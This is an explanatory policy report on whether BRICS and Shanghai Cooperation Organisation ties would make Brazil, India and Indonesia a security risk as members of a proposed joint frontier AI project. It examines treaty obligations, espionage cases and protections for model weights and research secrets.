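# BRICS and Shanghai Cooperation Organisation ties as a security cost of admitting Global South states to a joint frontier AI project

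## The proposed project, its secrets and the states in question

A joint frontier AI project is a proposed programme, usually led by the United States, in which several governments would together develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Supporters want to share the cost of training these systems, keep any single country from controlling them, and protect them from theft by rivals, above all China and Russia. No such project exists as of December 2026, but researchers have described in some detail who would belong to one, naming almost only rich allies of the United States.

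Brazil, India and Indonesia are obvious candidates for a wider membership. They belong to the Global South, a loose political label for most states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East outside the rich allied group, and admitting them would make the project more representative of the people its decisions affect. But all three belong to BRICS, an intergovernmental group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. India is also a member, with China and Russia, of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a treaty-based Eurasian security body. Sceptics add that these states have weaker counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies and disloyal insiders) and information security (protecting data and systems against theft).

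Suppose the project existed and India asked to join. India would bring money, engineers and a larger population than all the likely founders combined. Even if the founders agreed to admit India, they would still have to decide what Indian staff and sites could have access to. An Indian engineer might work on the training code, or only on applications built on the finished model. A data centre near Mumbai might hold a copy of that model, or only pass queries to a copy in Texas. An Indian official on the governing board might read the results of unreleased experiments, or see only a summary before voting. Brazil and Indonesia would raise the same questions, but the answers could differ because their ties to China and Russia differ from India's.

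### Weights and research secrets

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are enormously expensive to produce. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) projected that a single frontier training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends held. The weights are stored as a file. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, the file takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies it can run the model on suitable computers and train it further for purposes its makers would have refused. The theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original, and nobody can recall the copy.

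Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that would help a rival train an equally good model. Some are in code repositories and internal documents, and a good deal are in the heads of the people who did the work. Those people can reveal secrets without copying anything when they change employer, talk too freely at a conference or take money from a foreign intelligence service. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and spied for the Soviet Union, giving it knowledge of how the bomb worked.

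The two kinds of secret therefore need different protections. A project can protect weights by keeping few copies on few machines, limiting who can log in, and capping how much data can leave. These measures do little to protect a training method that a researcher can explain in ten minutes. For research secrets, the project has to rely on vetting people, dividing the work so that each person sees only part of it, and monitoring travel and foreign contacts. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, though that model is fixed and falls behind as newer ones appear. A thief needs chips and time to benefit from a stolen method, but it may then improve every later model the thief trains.

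Hosting and staffing are separate risks of admitting a state. A state that holds no weights could still send researchers who learn most of the important secrets, while another could host a sealed data centre whose local staff learn nothing about how the model was made. Here, full access means membership that lets a state's staff or sites handle weights or research secrets. Limited access means membership with votes, shares or use of the models, but without handling weights or secrets.

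The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND, a US research institute, where Sella Nevo and colleagues set out five security levels in a 2024 report. Each level names the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs with little skill or money.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easiest.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
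- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major states.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how motivated the attacker is. A state that would make an ordinary effort against most targets might commit its best people for years to stealing the weights of a leading model. Belfield therefore treats SL4 and SL5 as necessary against determined states, and wrote in September 2024 that no AI company yet met even SL3. The scale rates only the protection of weights, so a project whose site satisfied SL5 could still lose its methods through a departing researcher.

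Security at SL4 or SL5 would also change who may work on the project. Belfield writes that staff at many government facilities must be citizens, sometimes by birth, and must have no close friends or family in adversarial states whom a foreign service could threaten. They may also have to disclose their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, get approval before travelling to a scientific conference, and leave their own devices outside. A multinational project could not apply the citizenship rule unchanged and would need a substitute, most likely an agreement that each member accepts the others' security clearances. Every member would then depend on every other member's vetting, so any weakness in a candidate state's counterintelligence would be a problem for the whole project, provided that the state sends staff who handle secrets.

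### Who would belong under the main proposals

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the most concrete membership list. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill names nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), chosen because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry and were chosen for their bargaining power.

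MacAskill concedes that the list is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible route to any international control over AGI. The nine founders have roughly 9% of the world's people, while India, Indonesia and Brazil together have nearly a quarter.

The candidates could still join under the note's plan, because any government or company that buys equity and accepts the rules could become a non-founding member. Turning away a willing applicant would take a two-thirds majority. Only founders would host the data centres and hold the pieces of the encrypted weights. The invitation extends to China, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely. If China may buy in as a non-founding member, Brazil's ties to China are not a good reason to refuse Brazil the same membership. They could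 only be a reason to keep Brazil away from what the founders hold. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so its details deserve less weight than its structure, which lets states belong to the project without handling its secrets.

Belfield proposes a narrower public-private partnership between the US government, leading Western companies and allied liberal democracies: the United Kingdom and other European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Scientific megaprojects such as CERN and the International Space Station have included geopolitical adversaries, but Belfield rejects them as models because frontier AI has far greater military uses and the risk of espionage and model theft is very high. Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". The preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme,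 in which the United States led and sorted its allies into three tiers according to what they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft.

The paper does not discuss Brazil, India or Indonesia. All three hold competitive elections, so a test of democracy alone would not obviously exclude them, although whether they count as "liberal" democracies is open to dispute. They lack the long partnerships that Belfield relies on when answering worries about security, in which allies such as the Five Eyes and NATO members have satisfied Washington that they can keep its secrets. Brazil is formally a partial exception, because the United States named it a major non-NATO ally in 2019, a status that eases defence trade and research but carries no promise of mutual defence.

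Belfield also ranks frontier development by private companies, by one national government, and by the United States with its allies. The national project ranks first for security and the allied project second. The order of those two reverses for legitimacy, which is roughly the right to make decisions for others or people's belief in that right. The companies rank last on both. These rankings are one researcher's judgement and are not based on measurement. By this ranking, including even the closest allies weakens security somewhat and adds some legitimacy. The ranking does not show whether, or how quickly, that trade-off worsens as more states join. Forethought likewise lists harder information security, due to the larger number of actors, among the drawbacks of an international project compared with a purely American one.

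### Where the candidate states stand

Candidates with "BRICS ties" do not all have the same relationship with China and Russia. Their memberships are quite uneven, and two newer AI bodies make them more so. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists training personnel and joint research among WAICO's priorities. Pax Silica is the US-led coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) lists its seven founders as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South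 Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and reports 25 signatories by August 2026.

The table gives BRICS and SCO status at the end of 2025, and WAICO and Pax Silica status in the second half of 2026. A "partner" takes part in some of a grouping's meetings without being a member.

| State | BRICS | SCO | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Member | None | Signed | Not a founder |
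| India | Member | Member | Did not sign | Signatory (press reports) |
| Indonesia | Member | None | Signed | Not a founder |
| South Africa | Member | None | Signed | Not a founder |
| United Arab Emirates | Member | Partner | Not listed | Signatory (press reports) |
| Malaysia | Partner | None | Signed | Not a founder |
| Nigeria | Partner | None | Not listed | Not a founder |
| Kazakhstan | Partner | Member | Signed | Signatory |

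Some entries in the table are less certain than others. For WAICO, SESEC lists 37 members, the original 29 and eight that joined soon afterwards. In November, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. SESEC's list is therefore missing one member, so the Emirates and Nigeria, marked "not listed", are probably outside WAICO. The other states are marked "signed" because a signature does not yet bind a state as ratification does. In the last column, a state marked "not a founder" may still be among the eighteen that signed the Pax Silica declaration later. Press reports from early 2026 put India and the Emirates in that later group, and ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) puts Kazakhstan there.

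Most BRICS members are not in the SCO. BRICS lists eleven members if one counts Saudi Arabia, whose accession has remained ambiguous. Only China, Russia, India and Iran are full members of both groupings, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have no formal place in the SCO. An objection based on the SCO's security cooperation therefore applies to India and Kazakhstan but barely applies to the other states in the table. Membership alone does not show what either grouping obliges its members to do.

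India is the hardest case for judging candidates by the number of groupings they belong to. It is the only one of the three main candidates in both BRICS and the SCO, so it looks the most closely tied to China and Russia. Yet it stayed out of WAICO, which every other full member of the SCO signed. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons, and warns that India risks isolation by staying away. Brazil and Indonesia are outside the SCO but signed the Chinese agreement establishing WAICO. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) lists Brazil among the first signatories. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so the decision had cabinet-level backing. Because WAICO plans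 joint AI research, ties to it may prove more relevant to an AI project than ties to BRICS or the SCO, though it is too new to have a record.

Kazakhstan has a place in all four bodies, so neither camp has so far made its membership exclusive. Washington has considered changing that. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a draft American letter warning partners that they could not also join China's AI framework. The State Department had not sent the letter by mid-August, and ChinaTechNews reported that the text named neither China nor WAICO.

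### Exclusion, full admission or limited access

The founders of a joint project could answer a candidate in three broad ways. One is exclusion, which would keep the project to close allies, as in Belfield's proposal, and leave Brazil, India and Indonesia as customers or as recipients of whatever benefits the members chose to share. Ties to rivals are not enough to justify exclusion on security grounds. Its supporters would also have to show that those ties, or the candidates' weak defences, would noticeably raise the chance of theft, and that withholding access to weights and research secrets would not bring the risk back down.

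Full admission would let the candidates' staff and sites handle secrets on the same terms as other members'. This option answers the complaint about representation most fully. Its defenders would have to show either that the candidates can meet the standard of protection the founders demand of one another, or that the added risk is small compared with the risk a project of nine states already faces.

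Admission with limited access falls between these two options and resembles Forethought's proposal for non-founding members. A candidate state would hold votes and shares and use the models, while others kept the weights and research secrets. Whether this works depends largely on whether those secrets can be protected in practice, since board members need information to vote sensibly and some of that information is itself worth stealing. It also depends on whether the Indian, Brazilian and Indonesian governments would regard such a membership as a real share in the project's decisions.

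## What BRICS and SCO membership requires a state to do and share

BRICS membership does not commit India or Brazil to share with China or Russia what their staff see in the project. BRICS members' commitments to one another are political, and those on technology let each government decide what to contribute. The SCO is based on treaties, which oblige India to cooperate with China and Russia, chiefly against terrorism, but let a member withhold information whose disclosure would harm it.

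### BRICS works by declaration

BRICS has no founding treaty, charter or permanent secretariat. The chair passes to a different member each year (India in 2026, China in 2027), and the leaders adopt by consensus an annual declaration that no court can enforce. *Managing Divergence* (Sahai 2026), an analysis for the think tank Carnegie India, describes the membership criteria as undefined. Saudi Arabia takes part in meetings without having formally accepted its 2023 invitation. The grouping's development bank and shared currency reserve do have treaties, but those cover finance.

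A declaration can still influence what governments do. Officials cite it when they ask for a working group or a budget, and a government that has publicly praised cooperation may find a small request awkward to refuse. Refusing would not, however, break any legal obligation.

### Security and technology channels within BRICS

BRICS members' national security advisers meet regularly. In New Delhi in September 2016, they agreed to share information on cybersecurity and to improve cooperation between technical and law-enforcement agencies (Rao, *BRICS countries and cybersecurity policy*). They had already launched a working group on security in the use of information and communication technologies (ICTs). *Security in the Use of Information and Communications Technologies* (2025), a BRICS note from Brazil's year as chair, dates the launch to 2013, while Chandola and Patil's *Balancing Development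 and Digital Harms* (2025) dates it to 2015. The group follows a roadmap with five lines of work: policy exchanges, links between computer emergency response teams, law-enforcement cooperation, research and development, and academic exchange.

A computer emergency response team (CERT) handles serious cyberattacks, usually for a whole country, and exchanges warnings with other CERTs about malicious software, the addresses attackers use and the flaws they exploit. After the working group's tenth meeting, in Moscow, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced a register of BRICS contact points for exchanging information on computer attacks, according to TV BRICS's *BRICS countries to establish registry of contact points for sharing information*. In their Rio de Janeiro declaration of July 2025, BRICS leaders welcomed negotiations on two memoranda of understanding, one among the CERTs and one on law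 enforcement (BRICS, 2025). Such memoranda normally create no legal duty, even when signed. In the *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026), the foreign ministers noted progress on the roadmap but mentioned no signed memorandum.

Suppose the joint project ran a sealed data centre near Mumbai and hackers broke into its network. Indian rules require data centres to report such incidents to the national CERT within six hours. If the CERT then described the attack to its BRICS contacts, the message could reveal which software the site ran and where its defences had failed. This might help the next attacker, though the message would contain no weights or training methods. The roadmap does not oblige India to send such a message, so the founders could ask India to promise in advance not to.

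Financial regulators use a separate channel, the BRICS Rapid Information Security Channel, to deal with cyber threats to financial institutions. Chandola and Patil date its first joint drills to 2024. Telecoms officials meet in the BRICS ICT Working Group. Its May meeting covered future networks, innovation and digital public infrastructure, among other subjects not closely related to frontier AI, according to News On AIR's *India hosts second BRICS ICT Working Group meeting under 2026 Presidency* (2026).

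Scientific cooperation is closer to the work a joint project would need to protect. In 2025 BRICS science ministers extended their memorandum on science, technology and innovation to Indonesia and endorsed an innovation plan running to 2030. A researcher who worked on both a BRICS programme and the joint project could carry a method from one to the other. But each government chooses which programmes to join, and in May 2026 the foreign ministers backed technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms based on national priorities". They also welcomed a task force on submarine cables between BRICS countries, which could later affect the risk of spying and dependence on equipment.

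Chandola and Patil, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, judged in March 2025 that this activity had produced no substantive international framework on cybersecurity. They added that some members have bilateral arrangements with one another. Those arrangements could contain firmer promises than any BRICS text, so the founders would have to ask each candidate separately for its own.

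The most demanding rules that BRICS leaders have endorsed are in the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which provides for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes. In Rio, the leaders urged all states to sign and ratify it. Once it is in force, Russia or China could ask Brazil for data held there, and Brazil could refuse if complying would harm its security. A BRICS member would have a duty to answer such requests only if it ratified the convention, which is also open to American allies.

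### The 2025 AI statement and the New Delhi Declaration

In 2025 BRICS leaders also issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. Its guidelines cover only non-military uses, and governments are to apply them through domestic law or existing international frameworks that apply to them. The leaders asked for easier access to AI technology and its critical components, and encouraged open-source development, in which makers publish their software for others to use and alter. But they limited the encouragement of open source to what is "in line with national policies and priorities", and said access to data should respect intellectual property and national security, so a government could endorse the whole statement and still keep a model secret.

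In one paragraph that bears directly on a joint project, BRICS leaders warned that artificial general intelligence "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence. A project with nine mostly rich founders would fit that description fairly well. The leaders undertook to seek a common position and coordinate it in international forums, but they did not ask anyone to hand over model weights. For the founders, this bears more on how Brazil or India might vote on a board than on the risk of theft.

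The leaders returned to these subjects in the New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026. SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026) quotes their promise of closer collaboration on ICTs "based on each country's national priorities and international commitments". The last two words help a candidate state, because a secrecy agreement with the joint project would be an international commitment. The leaders also called for common rules on supply-chain security and an "objective approach" to the security of ICT products. That wording suits China, whose equipment makers face bans in several Western countries, but it doesn't commit any member to buying from them.

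The passages on AI are broader and less demanding. According to Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026), the leaders sought better access to AI resources and more cooperation in AI science, and committed to implementing the 2025 statement. They acknowledged India's AI summit of February 2026 and China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. In finance, they welcomed sharing experience on cybersecurity and AI, and stressed the value of annual cyber exercises. In education, they encouraged academic mobility and partnerships between institutions.

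Promises like these mostly produce meetings. In the declaration reproduced by El Ciudadano (*BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, 2026), the leaders count more than 400 meetings and engagements in thirty Indian cities during India's year as chair. These meetings give Chinese and Russian officials regular contact with Indian counterparts, which a foreign service can use with or without a treaty.

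### Xi Jinping's offers in New Delhi

At the same summit, China's president, Xi Jinping, offered the other members an open-source AI zone, a cloud platform for digital industry and an alliance for training engineers. *Before Trump Meets Xi, Look at What China Just Gave BRICS* (Khalid, 2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, describes the package as cheap for China and valuable to the recipients. A health ministry could download an openly released model, run it on its own servers and retrain it in local languages. China would gain influence because ministries that build on its models also adopt the engineering habits that come with them.

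Khalid doubts that all of it will arrive. Serving a model to millions of people takes chips, cooling and electricity that most members lack, so the cloud platform is most likely to come late. The training alliance might provide training places for engineers, or it might produce only memoranda. Khalid also points out that the New Delhi Declaration contains nothing on free download and adaptation of models, and that India wants to build its own models.

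Under these offers, technology would flow mainly out of China. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own isolated machines does not have to send anything back. The cloud platform is more worrying because its operator might be able to read whatever customers store or process there, including any project documents an official carelessly uploaded. Training would put engineers in touch with Chinese instructors, and some of those engineers might later apply to work on the joint project. No BRICS member has to accept any part of the package.

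### The SCO's treaties and what they ask of India

The SCO has a firmer legal basis than BRICS because its Charter, signed in 2002, is a binding treaty. India, a full member since 2017, agreed in a 2016 memorandum to accede to the organisation's existing treaties. The Charter commits members to fight terrorism, separatism and extremism together and to cooperate in fields that include science and technology, but it has no mutual-defence clause. Members decide by consensus and carry out decisions under their national laws. A member with no interest in a project may stay out while the others proceed. The Charter does not affect members' obligations under other treaties.

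SCO members do most of their sharing through the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure, a permanent body in Tashkent. Their security agencies send it information on groups they regard as terrorist, separatist or extremist. Its staff keep a database of those groups, their leaders, members and funding, and help with joint exercises and searches for suspects. The underlying treaty, the Shanghai Convention of 2001, obliges its parties to exchange information and to assist one another on request, though a party may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. India takes an active part, and chaired the structure's council for a year from October 2021.

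This duty to share information with China and Russia is real, but it concerns suspects. It could still affect a joint project through its staff. "Separatism" and "extremism" can be interpreted broadly, so China might ask India about a Uyghur engineer at a project site in Bengaluru. Details of the engineer's job, family and travel would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. India could refuse, and the project's founders could make refusing such requests a condition of joining.

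The SCO's 2009 agreement on international information security commits its parties to cooperate against cybercrime, terrorism, "information weapons" and information that harms other states' political and social systems. They are also to work towards joint monitoring of threats and to exchange expertise. But under its article on protecting information, the agreement does not oblige any party to provide information, and it gives no grounds for a transfer that could damage national interests. It also excludes state secrets from the exchange unless the parties make a separate agreement to cover them. The agreement very probably binds India, given the undertaking India made on joining, but it gives China and Russia no claim to anything India holds in confidence.

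A separate 2004 agreement governs how members protect classified information that they choose to pass through the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure. It too probably applies to India. The agreement makes sharing secrets easier but does not require it. India's partners in the joint project would still want a written promise that their material will never go through that body.

The parties to the SCO's 2007 treaty on good-neighbourliness promise not to join alliances or organisations directed against one another. If that promise binds India, China could argue that it bars India from joining an American-led project built to stay ahead of China. The argument would be open to dispute and has little precedent. India remains in the SCO while belonging to the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia that Beijing regards as hostile.

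### WAICO, where Brazil and Indonesia signed

Until Brazil and Indonesia ratify WAICO's founding agreement, international law requires only that they not defeat its purpose. WAICO's planned training and joint research do not in themselves create a duty to hand over research done with other partners. A firmer answer depends on the agreement's clauses on research results, seconded staff and confidentiality, which the joint project's founders would have to examine before giving Brazilian or Indonesian researchers full access.

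The organisation's entry rule is unusually loose. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international AI governance bodies and instruments. They classified four as admitting states by shared values, one by capability, three by region, three as clubs and four as open to any state. They put WAICO in the open group and the BRICS AI statement among the clubs. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published in June 2026, before any state had signed, so they worked from WAICO's proposed design. If the final agreement kept membership open to any state, a signature is fairly weak evidence of a government's loyalties, because joining required no declaration of shared political values.

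### How far members refuse to go along

India has often declined to endorse SCO positions. It has repeatedly refused to endorse the paragraphs of summit declarations that support China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and in 2023 it declined to back the organisation's economic strategy to 2030. SCO defence ministers ended their June 2025 meeting without a joint statement because India's minister would not sign a text that omitted a terrorist attack in Kashmir. That month India also took no part in an SCO statement condemning Israeli strikes on Iran.

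BRICS members have found it harder to agree since the group expanded. The foreign ministers' meeting in May 2026 produced no joint statement, so India issued a chair's statement instead. It recorded "differing views among some members" on the war in the Middle East, and a member's reservations on each of two other paragraphs, about Gaza and the Red Sea. Sahai contrasts this with 2025, when the members jointly condemned strikes on Iran. The difference was that in 2026 some members were directly involved in the fighting.

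By September, BRICS leaders had adopted the New Delhi Declaration by consensus after negotiations over differences between Iran and the Emirates, as Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reported. In Xinhua's Chinese text of the declaration, the leaders expressed deep concern about the Middle East and reaffirmed "our respective national positions".

A grouping that struggles to agree on a war its members are fighting is unlikely to impose a duty to share frontier AI. Members' public refusals to accept parts of joint statements are weaker evidence of how their officials act in private. A government gains credit at home when it publicly rejects a paragraph, but an official who turns down a quiet request from a Russian counterpart gains nothing and may lose a useful contact. India's record is also weak evidence about Brazil and Indonesia, which have had fewer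 chances to see how China responds when they refuse.

### The channels compared

In the table, "project secrets" means weights, research secrets or security details that the joint project has entrusted to a member. The entries on whether these secrets could pass through each channel are inferences from the channel's rules and purpose.

| Channel | Legal force | What flows through it | Could project secrets pass? |
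|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS declarations and 2025 AI statement | Political | Shared positions and general promises | No duty, and no technical exchange |
| BRICS ICT-security group and CERT contacts | Political; two memoranda under negotiation in July 2025 | Attack reports, advice, policy exchange | Details of an attack on a project site could |
| BRICS Rapid Information Security Channel | Political | Cyber threats to finance, joint drills | Unlikely |
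| BRICS science programmes | Memorandum of understanding | Joint research and exchanges | Through researchers who work on both |
| Xi's September 2026 offers | Offers a state may decline | Chinese models, cloud services, training | If users put project material on the cloud platform, or through trainees |
| SCO anti-terrorist structure and Shanghai Convention | Binding on India | Data on suspects and banned groups | Personal details of project staff could, if India agreed |
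| SCO 2004 agreement on classified information | Binding, probably on India | Secrets that members choose to pass within the anti-terrorist structure | Only if India chose to supply them |
| SCO 2009 information-security agreement | Binding, probably on India | Threat information and expertise | No duty; state secrets excluded without a separate agreement |
| WAICO | Binding on ratification; Brazil and Indonesia signed, India did not | Training and joint research planned | Through joint research; any duty depends on the agreement's terms |

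## How a tie to China or Russia could lead to theft

Neither BRICS nor the SCO obliges a member to hand over what a joint project entrusts to it, so a theft would have to happen some other way. A foreign service might recruit someone on the project, place its own officer there, or get in through equipment that a Chinese or Russian company supplied. A government might also give in to pressure, or tell a friendly counterpart what the project's board was planning. All five have been publicly documented or at least alleged. None of the cases involves frontier AI, and several come from NATO members, so their implications for the project have to be inferred.

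### Recruitment through official and scientific contact

Recruitment often starts with ordinary professional contact. An officer posing as a think-tank researcher meets a scientist at a conference and offers money for something harmless, such as a short paper on public developments in the field. The requests then become more specific, and by the time they concern confidential work, the scientist has already taken money and has a reason to keep quiet. The most valuable target in a joint project would be an engineer who understands a training method.

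Chinese intelligence officers using a think tank as cover recruited the Estonian oceanographer Tarmo Kõuts in 2018, according to a security official cited in the South China Morning Post's *Estonian ocean scientist gets three-year jail sentence for spying for China*. Kõuts had sat on the scientific committee of a NATO undersea research centre in Italy since 2006. The court heard his case behind closed doors, so the public does not know what he gave away. It confiscated 17,000 euros, according to the news report *Estonian ocean scientist convicted of spying for China*. If that is close to what he received, China paid very little for a source on a NATO committee.

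More recent cases come from two likely founders of the project. The Danish newspaper article *Flere end 100 forskere lokket i kinesisk fælde, siger efterretningstjeneste* (Sjöberg, 2026) reports a warning from British intelligence that an institute close to China's intelligence service had drawn in more than 100 researchers and bought access to advanced research. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S.* reports that in November 2026 US prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen with travelling repeatedly to the United States to collect intelligence under cover of a think-tank job. The case has no verdict yet. Estonia, Britain and the United States belong to neither BRICS nor the SCO. The groupings' meetings would give Chinese and Russian officers more occasions to meet Indian or Brazilian staff, but the officers can evidently operate without those meetings.

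This kind of theft is easiest to prevent before a recruiter first pays a researcher. If researchers must report foreign contacts and get approval for paid outside work, a recruiter has to persuade them to break a rule at the start. The founders could also bar anyone who handles research secrets from joining BRICS or WAICO research programmes. A researcher determined to hide the contact could still evade all these measures.

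### Russian officers with Brazilian identities

A foreign service can also send its own officers under false identities. Russia did this on a large scale in Brazil, according to a New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald in 2025. Brazilian police identified at least nine Russian officers who had lived as Brazilians, some for years. Brazil issues a birth certificate for a child born in a rural area if someone declares the birth before two witnesses, with no confirmation from a hospital. An officer with a certificate can then apply for genuine voter registration, military papers and finally a passport. One officer, Artem Shmyrev, ran a 3D-printing company in Rio de Janeiro whose clients included the Brazilian military.

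The best-known of the nine is Sergey Cherkasov, whom Western agencies describe as a Russian military intelligence officer. He arrived in Brazil in 2010 and took the identity "Victor Muller Ferreira". Under that name he studied in Dublin and at Johns Hopkins University in the United States, then won an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In April 2022 Dutch border officials refused him entry, and the CIA alerted Brazil's Federal Police, who arrested him on a charge of using fraudulent documents. Police then searched millions of records for "ghosts", people with valid birth certificates but no sign of a childhood in Brazil. Most of the officers they identified had already left Brazil. In late 2024 Brazil circulated the officers' photographs and fingerprints through Interpol, which probably ended their careers abroad.

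Russia wanted Brazilian identities mainly for use elsewhere. *Governo Lula abre caminho pra retorno de suposto espião à Rússia* (Prazeres, 2026) reports that neither Brazilian nor American investigators found evidence that Cherkasov had spied on Brazil. An officer like Cherkasov would apply for a job at a joint project as a Brazilian engineer. If members accepted one another's security clearances, an American site might rely on Brazil's check of his Brazilian identity papers.

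Keeping Brazil out of the project would not prevent this. Cherkasov got into an American university without the help of a security agreement, and the project's companies and contractors would probably go on hiring foreigners. Checking that his passport was valid would not have caught him, because the passport was real. Vetting works better if it looks for traces of a real childhood, such as school records, relatives and old neighbours.

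### Dependence on Chinese or Russian equipment

Equipment can expose secrets when its supplier keeps some control over it. The supplier's engineers may need regular access for maintenance, or its software updates may install code that copies data. The buyer may be unable to replace the equipment quickly even after finding a problem. For a joint project, this risk matters most in equipment that connects to the data centre or holds staff communications.

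India depends on Russia mainly for weapons. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), puts Russia's share of India's major arms imports at 40% in 2021–25, down from 51% in 2016–20 and 70% in 2011–15. India's total imports barely changed between 2016–20 and 2021–25, so the volume of Russian deliveries fell by about a quarter. These figures count new deliveries, but India will need Russian spare parts for its older aircraft, tanks and submarines long after it stops ordering new ones.

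India's Russian-built fighters matter only indirectly to the security of model weights stored in Mumbai. The aircraft give Russia no access to the weights, but Russian technicians visit Indian bases, and Russia can delay spare parts when it wants something from India. American officials have worried more about Russian air-defence systems operating close to American aircraft, which is a separate problem from the theft of weights.

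Brazil and Indonesia depend more on Chinese telecoms equipment and cloud services than on Russian arms. The Chinese company Huawei has supplied Brazilian telecoms operators for more than two decades. When Brazil auctioned 5G frequencies in 2021, it let operators keep buying from Huawei but planned a separate government network with stricter rules for suppliers. Huawei also sells cloud services from data centres in Brazil. In Indonesia, Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE, supply major mobile operators, Alibaba has run cloud data centres near Jakarta since 2018, and the national cyber agency has a training agreement with Huawei. India left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021, although some older Indian networks still contain their equipment.

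The best-known allegation of theft through such equipment concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed sources, reported that computers there had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union's leadership denied this. A joint project could avoid most of this risk by installing its own equipment and encrypting everything that leaves the site. A Chinese-made router on the public network would then expose how much data passed and when, but not the contents.

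A member can also pass on equipment that it promised to keep. In March 2025 the New York Times alleged that H R Smith, a British aerospace group, had sold almost $2 million of transmitters, antennas and other sensitive technology to Hindustan Aeronautics, an Indian state company that supplies Russia's arms export agency. According to Republic World's *India Slams ‘Factually Incorrect’ Report*, the newspaper alleged that the Indian company sold parts with identical product codes to a Russian buyer within days of receiving the British shipments.

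Both sides of the sale rejected the story. A source in New Delhi told Deccan Herald that the report was "factually incorrect and misleading" and that the Indian company had met all its obligations on trade controls and end use. HR Smith said its products were for a search-and-rescue network and that the only apparent link was a customs code covering many kinds of goods. That objection is fair because a shared code cannot identify a particular part. The timing raises some suspicion but does not prove that any British part reached Russia.

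The evidence against private traders is stronger. Investigate Europe's *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions* tracked more than 700 cargoes of aircraft parts, worth over $50 million, from Western companies' premises to India and on to Russia between January 2023 and September 2024. The customs data do not show that the Indian government arranged this trade, but the trade is a reason for the founders to inspect any AI chips they ship to India and check later that the chips are still there. It is much weaker evidence about the risk to model weights and research secrets, which do not pass through customs.

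### Pressure on the government

A rival can demand a concession in return for something a government badly wants. Russia appears to be trying this in Brazil. Meduza's *Russia wants a suspected spy back from Brazil* (2026) summarises press reports, based on unnamed sources, of talks on exchanging Cherkasov for Letícia Villar, a former player in Brazil's national beach football team. Russian border guards arrested Villar in July 2025 with 6.13 grams of hashish, and a court imposed a sentence of five years and two months. In November 2026 Villar wrote to Brazil's president asking for help.

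In 2023, Brazil refused an American request to extradite Cherkasov. In July 2026, months before reports of a swap, its government ordered him expelled to Russia once he finished his five-year sentence or a court released him. *EUA reagem à decisão do Brasil de permitir retorno de espião* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports that the US State Department was "deeply concerned". Counted from his arrest in April 2022, his sentence ends in April 2027, so in a swap now Brazil would give up only a few months of custody of someone it never accused of spying on Brazilians.

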